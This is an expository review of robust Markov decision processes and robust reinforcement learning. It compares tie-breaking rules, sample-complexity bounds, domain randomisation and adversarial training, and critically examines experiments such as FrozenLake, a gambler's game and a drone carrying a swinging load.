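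Goyal and Grand-Clement also tested both policies on the same 10,000 random kernels near the nominal one. With independent errors and τ = 0.09, the factor policy earned an average of 73.77 on the patient problem, and the s-rectangular policy earned 64.94. The factor policy also did better in all their other random tests. This supports their view that the s-rectangular set is too conservative for typical errors. But they didn't report how the nominal optimal policy did on the patient problem's random kernels, so the tests don't show whether either kind of robustness improved the average on that problem.

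### Breaking ties among robust policies

If the uncertainty set is so large that every policy fails in the worst case, worst-case planning cannot rank the policies. Suppose the only reward, worth 1, is across a river. A small ferry runs with probability ξ and a large one with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. Trying either ferry has no penalty. At ξ = 0 neither ferry runs, so every policy has a robust value of zero, including staying at home, even though the large ferry is twice as likely to run as the small one at every other ξ.

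This example simplifies one by Abate and colleagues, whose tie-breaking rule would choose the large ferry. The rule selects a policy that is optimal in the worst case and also *best-effort*, meaning that no other policy dominates it. One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well under every kernel in the set and better under at least one. In their version, the agent can keep trying to reach a rewarding state. With γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.1, both actions have a robust value of zero, but the better action is worth 2.47 and the other 1.41.

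One choice dominates the other only because the two ferries' probabilities are linked. If the probabilities could vary independently, the small ferry might run on a day when the large one did not, so neither choice would dominate and both would be best-effort.

To find such a policy, the algorithm of Abate and colleagues first runs robust value iteration and keeps all actions that are optimal in the worst case. If there are ties, it runs value iteration again with only these actions, under the most favourable kernel. If ties remain, it compares how quickly the values change as the kernel moves away from the worst or the best case.

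Abate and colleagues tested this on grids where the agent can make each move in two ways, one with a fixed slip probability and one with an uncertain slip probability that is never higher. The two are equally good in the worst case, but otherwise the uncertain one can be better and is never worse. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, mostly chose whichever action came first in the model, so it picked the better action in about 20% to 90% of states, depending on the order. With the second round of value iteration, it picked the better action in every state.

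The extra round increased the running time from 2.0 to 3.9 seconds on a grid with 100 states and from 48.9 to 54.4 seconds on one with 10,000. A separate implementation for s-rectangular sets compared rates of change instead, and this added less than 10% to the running time.

The tie-breaking rule does not help with the goal 1,000 steps away, because there is no tie: setting out has a robust value of about −0.00096, and staying put has a value of 0. Abate and colleagues prove that when only one policy is optimal in the worst case, that policy is already best-effort. Setting out does not dominate staying put, because it does slightly worse when every step slips 1% of the time, even though its gain at a slip probability of 0.0001 is far larger than that loss. If setting out carried no penalty, its robust value would be 0.00004, and the planner would set out without the rule.

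Abate and colleagues suggest extending the rule to policies that are nearly optimal in the worst case, but leave this to future work. A tolerance of 0.001 would be enough to let the agent set out for the distant goal. For the two-route problem with L = 2, the tolerance would have to be 0.27, because in the worst case the long route is worth 0.73 and the short route is worth 1.

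## Learned policies tested under changed dynamics

The planners described so far start from a complete table of transition probabilities. Most simulators have no such table. They take a state and an action and return one possible next state, and there may be too many states to list. To guard against errors in such a simulator, a learner has to estimate the worst case from samples or use an objective that is easier to compute.

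### Robust value iteration from samples

Panaganti and Kalathil estimate the nominal kernel from simulated transitions, build an uncertainty set around the estimate, and then run robust value iteration.

In ordinary planning, the estimated value of a step is correct on average because it is a linear function of the observed frequencies. A worst-case value is usually not linear, so its estimate can be wrong on average. For example, a chi-square set of radius σ around a step that slips with probability p allows slip probabilities of up to p + √(σp(1 − p)). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.01, this limit is 0.060. But 37% of 100-step samples contain no slips, which makes the estimated limit zero. The average estimate over all possible samples is 0.048, about a fifth too low.

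Because of this bias, Panaganti and Kalathil bound the sampling error for all possible value functions at once, which adds a factor equal to the number of states. The next table compares their guarantees with those of Shi et al., omitting constants and logarithms. S is the number of states, A the number of actions, σ the radius and α the largest acceptable loss of robust value. For comparison, ordinary learning needs about SA/[(1 − γ)³α²] samples in total.

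| Uncertainty set | Panaganti and Kalathil | Shi et al. |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | S²A / [(1 − γ)⁴α²] | SA / [(1 − γ)² max(1 − γ, σ) α²] |
| Chi-square | S²A(1 + σ) / [(1 − γ)⁴α²] | SA(1 + σ) / [(1 − γ)⁴α²] |
| KL | S²A · exp(1/(1 − γ)) / [σ²(1 − γ)⁴α²] | – |

Panaganti and Kalathil left open whether robust learning requires the extra factors for total variation or whether those factors came from their proof. Shi et al. settled the question with a lower bound that matches their own guarantee up to logarithmic factors. Learning a robust policy with a total variation set therefore never takes more samples than ordinary learning.

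Chi-square sets can require many more samples. Shi et al. prove that, at a radius of about 1, robust learning with these sets needs 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples as ordinary learning, or 100 times as many for γ = 0.99. For very large radii, the number of samples grows in proportion to the radius.

The shape of the uncertainty set affects how much it matters if the learner's sample misses a rare slip. Suppose each step of a 100-step route has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slipping. A chi-square set of radius 1 then allows slip probabilities of up to 0.0101, and the worst-case chance of arriving is 0.36. But if the sample contains no slips, the set contains only the nominal kernel, and the worst-case chance of arriving is 1. The learner needs about 30,000 samples of a step for a 95% chance of seeing at least one slip. With a total variation set of radius 0.01, the highest allowed slip probability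 is 0.0101 if the nominal kernel includes the slip and 0.01 if it doesn't, so missing the slip barely changes the worst case.

These guarantees require far more data than experiments use. For a grid with 64 states and four actions, γ = 0.99 and an acceptable loss of 0.1, Panaganti and Kalathil's total variation theorem requires about 10¹⁵ samples per state and action. In one experiment, they learned policies from 100, 500 and 3,000 samples and found that, with enough samples, the policies performed much like the exact robust policy.

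When there are too many states to sample one by one, the learner needs a more compact model. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Duple Perturbation Robustness in Low-rank MDPs*, write each transition probability as the dot product of two short vectors, one for the current state and action and one for the next state. They let the opponent change both vectors. To keep the computation manageable, they also allow changes that no longer produce valid probabilities.

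Their string-guessing example shows the effect of this shortcut when rewards are sparse. A player has to guess m binary digits in a row, and a single mistake rules out any reward. After the last correct guess, the player receives 1 at each of the remaining H − m steps. If each step can go wrong with probability δ, a player who knows the digits has a worst-case value of (1 − δ)ᵐ(H − m), which shrinks in the same way as the value of the two-route chain. The cheaper method gives a lower figure:

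(H − m) − δ · [(H − 1) + (H − 2) + … + (H − m)].

With H = 200, δ = 0.01 and ten digits, the exact and approximate worst-case values are close, at 171.8 and 170.6. With 100 digits, the exact value is 36.6, but the approximate method, which takes less computation, gives −49.5 even though the game has no negative rewards. An approximate worst case can therefore be far more pessimistic than the exact one on long chains.

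### Randomised simulators

In *domain randomisation*, the designer varies properties such as mass, friction or slip probability between training runs. The learner maximises its average return over all the runs, so it doesn't need to compute a worst case. These properties usually stay fixed within a run, so the same error applies at every step, as with the tyre grip in the earlier cart example.

Suppose the slip probability in the two-route example is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.01, and the left route has 100 exposed moves. L is the nominal value of going left, and going right is worth 1. Different training objectives then give left the following values:

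| Objective | Left, L = 1.01 | Left, L = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all simulators | 0.64 | 1.26 |
| Average over the worst tenth | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Worst simulator | 0.37 | 0.73 |

At L = 1.01, all three objectives favour going right. At L = 2, maximising the average over all simulators favours going left, while the other two objectives still favour going right. Domain randomisation is therefore less cautious than worst-case planning. Being less cautious can help when the distant reward is much more valuable.

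The average also depends on what fraction of the simulators have slips. If 99% of them have no slips and the rest slip 1% of the time, going left has an average value of 1.004 at L = 1.01, so the learner goes left. It loses 0.63 whenever the real environment has slips.

Some methods labelled "robust" also maximise an average. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) call worst-case analysis overly pessimistic and aim for good expected performance over a range of dynamics. Their method learns how often a policy will encounter certain features of the environment, and combines this with separate weights for the rewards and the dynamics. It can then estimate action values for a new combination of rewards and dynamics without further training. Only the first transition in the estimate follows the new dynamics exactly, and Nikulski and colleagues bound the error from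 later ones.

On a grid, the method chose the correct action in 93.6% of cases for unseen combinations of rewards and dynamics, compared with 86.7% for an earlier method. A version trained only on varying dynamics reached 91.3%. These figures do not measure how much the wrong actions reduced the return, which can depend on where the errors occur. In the two-route example, only the action at the start matters.

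### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training searches for the changes that most reduce the current policy's return. One learner is trained to raise the return, while a second, the adversary, pushes on the robot or alters its dynamics to lower it. The two usually take turns training. This approximates the game underlying a robust MDP, but because the adversary is also learning, it may miss the most damaging change.

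Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, try to reduce this risk by replacing the search for a harmful distribution with a search for a single number. If V is the value of the next state, its lowest expectation over a KL set of radius κ equals the maximum over η > 0 of

−(1/η) · log E[exp(−ηV)] − κ/η,

where the expectation uses the nominal kernel. A larger η gives more weight to bad next states. For example, suppose the next state is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. With κ = 0.05, the best η is about 0.85, and the expected value falls from 0.9 to 0.79. A neural network predicts a suitable η from the current state and action, so the learner does not have to solve for it from scratch each time.

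As with any KL set, the formula gives no protection if the simulator always returns the same next state. Kim and Sreenath's simulators are deterministic, so they draw next states from several simulators with different physical parameters. They also train more often on simulators where the policy does badly. Simulator k receives a weight proportional to

ρₖ · exp(−βhₖ),

where ρₖ is its original weight, hₖ is the average value of the next states it produces, and β controls how strongly the method favours bad cases. With three equally weighted simulators, values of 1, 0.6 and 0.4, and β = 2, the weights become 15%, 34% and 51%. If none of the simulators includes slipping, however, no choice of weights can prepare the policy for it.

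### Rewards and dangers that the learner never sees

Sparse rewards make adversarial training harder because the adversary can keep the learner from reaching the only reward. In the string game with ten digits, a learner that guesses at random succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average. If an adversary also makes half of the correct guesses fail, the learner succeeds about once in a million attempts. Before the first success, every attempt has a return of zero, so the learner can't learn which guesses are good. The adversary learns nothing either, because every disturbance appears equally effective.

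A learner that already knows the digits would succeed once in 1,024 attempts against the same adversary, which is often enough for it to keep learning. This is a reason to introduce the adversary late or start with a weak one. Kim and Sreenath schedule the adversary's budget as one of their measures to stabilise training.

In the two-route example, an adversary that is too strong at first can also leave the learner choosing the cautious route after the danger has fallen. Suppose left is worth 3 in the nominal model but only 0.02 at first, when the adversary can make 5% of moves slip. The learner soon settles on right. If the adversary's limit later drops to 1%, left is worth 1.10, but a learner that no longer tries left will not correct its low estimate.

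States that become dangerous only after a perturbation cause a different problem, because the learner needs to know their values to compute the worst case but may never visit them during training. Li, Ren and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Policy Learning for Robust Markov Decision Process with a Mismatched Generative Model*, using a two-step task that gives its reward at the end of the episode.

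In one test, the agent first chooses between actions a₀ and a₁, which take it to one of four states, and then chooses again. Always choosing a₀ is optimal in training, with a return of 0.5. In the perturbed environment, a₀ can lead to state s₂ and a₁ to state s₄, each with probability up to u. The agent never reaches s₄ in training. Once u exceeds 0.02, the robust first choice is a₁.

Li, Ren and colleagues compared four methods for values of u from 0.001 to 0.5, allowing each 20,000 interactions with the training environment. One method computed the nominal optimal policy. Two were robust versions of Q-learning and SARSA, standard algorithms that update their estimates while moving through the environment. The fourth, their own, can request samples from any state, including s₄. Only the fourth method found the robust policy for every u, while the other three had large errors at high u. When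 the perturbation was random instead of adversarial, the robust policy still had a higher average return if the range was fairly large.

The robust versions of Q-learning and SARSA used the right objective but had no data on s₄. More interactions would not have helped, because s₄ is unreachable in the training environment. Panaganti and Kalathil avoid this problem by assuming that the simulator can start from any state, which is not possible for a robot that trains on real hardware.

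This test has only two steps, so errors cannot build up as they do on a long chain. The two first choices must also be nearly tied. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as they do elsewhere in the paper, a perturbation of 0.02 can lower the value of a₀ by at most 0.01, so its nominal advantage is no more than 0.01. The test supports the claim that nominal training can miss a danger entirely, but it does not measure the effect of long horizons.

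### A gambler and a frozen lake

Panaganti and Kalathil tested their algorithm on the two sparse-reward games mentioned earlier. In one, the gambler bets on flips of a coin with a nominal heads probability of 0.6 until she has $100 or nothing, and the only reward is 1 for reaching $100. They tested each policy in 1,000 games with coins that had other probabilities of heads. The ordinary policy's success rate dropped sharply as the probability of heads fell, while the robust policy did consistently better.

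A short calculation suggests how this happens. Without discounting, betting $1 at a time is optimal whenever heads is more likely than tails, because it gives a small advantage many chances to add up. When heads is less likely, betting as much as possible is optimal. The next table shows the chance of reaching $100 from $50:

| Probability of heads | $1 at a time | All $50 at once |
|---|---|---|
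| 0.60 | over 0.999 | 0.60 |
| 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The nominal policy takes about 250 bets on average, has one reward at the end and can fail permanently. Yet an error of 0.08 in the probability of winning each bet lowers its chance of success by less than 2 percentage points, because the gambler can usually recover from losing a dollar. The success rate collapses around the point where the average bet starts to lose money, falling from 88% to 12% as the probability of winning each bet drops from 0.51 to 0.49.

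Panaganti and Kalathil used a chi-square radius of 0.2 for this game, which allows the probability of heads to fall to 0.38. Without discounting, a planner that guards against this coin should bet all $50 at once. If the nominal model is correct, it would then win 60% of games instead of nearly all. Their total variation set, with a radius of 0.4, is even harsher because it allows a $1 bet to send the gambler straight to zero, which no real coin could do.

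The other game, FrozenLake, has an 8 × 8 grid with holes in the ice. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and falling into a hole ends the game. In the nominal model, each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.4. For the test, Panaganti and Kalathil lowered this probability to 0.2 and replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones. The robust policy again did consistently better than the ordinary one.

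FrozenLake resembles the two-route example more closely, since it has a single reward and no recovery from a fall. But reducing the probability of the intended direction from 0.4 to 0.2 changes each step by a total variation distance of 0.2, which is 20 times the change in the two-route example. The result therefore shows that robustness can help after large changes in transition probabilities, but it gives little evidence about changes of one percent.

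### Planning with a wrong model near the holes

Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, in *Online Robust Planning Under Model Uncertainty*, presented a more controlled FrozenLake test at the AAAI conference in 2026. Their algorithm is called Robust Sparse Sampling, where "sparse" refers to the number of samples, not to the rewards. Instead of computing a policy for the whole grid, it plans one move at a time:

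1. For each action, draw C possible next states from the model.
2. Do the same from each of those states, until the tree is H moves deep.
3. Work backwards from the end of the tree, using a worst-case average of the sampled values at each step.

The worst-case average is easy to compute because the algorithm assumes the model contains a failure state worth 0. With 50 samples and a total variation radius of 0.1, it replaces the five highest values with 0 and takes the mean.

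In the real environment, each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.4. In the planner's model, this probability is higher by ρ in the squares next to holes and correct everywhere else. The robust planner uses the worst-case average only in those squares. Shazman and colleagues ran 1,000 games for each setting, with a discount factor of 0.99 and trees three moves deep. The average discounted returns were as follows:

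| Model error ρ | Robust planner | Ordinary planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.177 | 0.172 |
| 0.2 | 0.171 | 0.123 |
| 0.3 | 0.145 | 0.109 |
| 0.4 | 0.126 | 0.098 |
| 0.5 | 0.127 | 0.080 |
| 0.6 | 0.118 | 0.080 |

The standard errors are about 0.01. An ordinary planner with the correct model earned 0.249, so an error of 0.1 near the holes reduces its return by almost a third. Robust planning recovers almost none of this loss, as the two planners differ by only 0.005, well within the noise. At an error of 0.2, it recovers about 38% of the loss. Shazman and colleagues describe the gap between the planners as widening with the error, but it is largest at 0.2 and fluctuates between 0.028 and 0.047 at larger errors.

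This version of FrozenLake has dense rewards. The agent receives 1/(d + 1)³ at each step, where d is its distance from the goal, and 1 for arriving. The planner searches only three moves ahead, so if the only reward were at the goal, it would have no basis for choosing a direction until it was within three moves of the goal. Searching deeper quickly requires too much computation. With four actions and 50 samples per action, a tree has about eight million branches at a depth of three, and each extra move multiplies this number by 200.

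For the same reason, the algorithm's performance guarantee does not apply to the experiment. With γ = 0.99, a radius of 0.1 and an acceptable loss of 0.3, the theorem requires a depth of 230 moves and more than two trillion samples per action at every node.

In the FrozenLake test, the real environment never matches the planner's optimistic model, so the results do not show how much return a robust planner loses when the model is right. A second test, in which a cart has to balance a pole for up to 200 steps, gives some indication. The cart receives a reward of nearly 1 at each step. Random noise disturbs the pole's angle, and the planner's model omits extra noise that occurs in a narrow zone near the centre of the track. The ordinary planner had higher returns when this extra noise was at the low end of the tested range. As the extra noise increased, the ordinary planner's returns eventually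 fell below the robust planner's, which stayed almost constant.

### A drone with a swinging load

Kim and Sreenath tested larger policies on two simulated robots. One was a two-legged walker, which receives rewards throughout the episode. They trained policies with the walker's mass, inertia, friction and motor strength at 0.8 to 1.2 times their normal values, then tested them at 0.5 to 1.5 times. Within the training range, their method performed about as well as PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Outside it, PPO's returns collapsed, while their method's returns declined modestly. Removing either the network that predicts η or the reweighting of simulators made the policy less robust.

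The other robot was a drone carrying a load on a flexible cable. Its task was to keep the load on a moving target path. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. The changed environment had a load of 0.5 kg, a cable of 1 m and random forces up to twice as strong. The table shows the typical distance from the path in centimetres, excluding runs that ended in a crash:

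| Training method | Training conditions | Changed conditions | Crashes after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| PPO with randomised simulators | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| Training on the worst simulators (EPOpt) | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| Training against an adversary (RARL) | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| Kim and Sreenath's method | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

Kim and Sreenath's policy is only 0.1 cm less accurate than PPO under training conditions and 8.8 cm more accurate after the dynamics change. EPOpt, which trains on the worst cases, loses much more accuracy under training conditions.

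The crash rates are less certain. Kim and Sreenath say they come from 20 episodes, but 12% and 16% of 20 are not whole numbers. If their own policy had no crashes in 20 episodes, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The evidence that it crashes less often than PPO is strong, but 20 episodes are too few to settle the comparison with randomised simulators. The distances also leave out the worst runs of the methods that crashed, which makes those methods look more accurate than they were.

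This test differs greatly from the two-route example in other ways too. The changes are large. The drone also gets constant feedback, so a policy can do well by correcting errors as they occur, whereas an agent on the chain has no choices left after the first move.

### Changing only the rewards

None of these experiments varies how sparse the rewards are with the dynamics fixed. The two FrozenLake tests use different rewards on similar grids, but they also differ in the planning method and in the size and location of the error. One therefore cannot attribute a difference between their results to the rewards.

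A direct test could compare three policies on a single map, using the same nominal and perturbed transition probabilities for each. One policy would train with a reward only at the goal, and another with partial credit that the agent keeps after a fall. A third could train with potential-based shaping, to show whether its effect on learning also changes robustness. Repeating the test with holes that send the agent back a few squares would separate the effect of sparse rewards from that of dead ends.

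A test of learned policies under changed dynamics should compare how often each policy reaches the goal, because partial credit raises an agent's return even if it never gets there.
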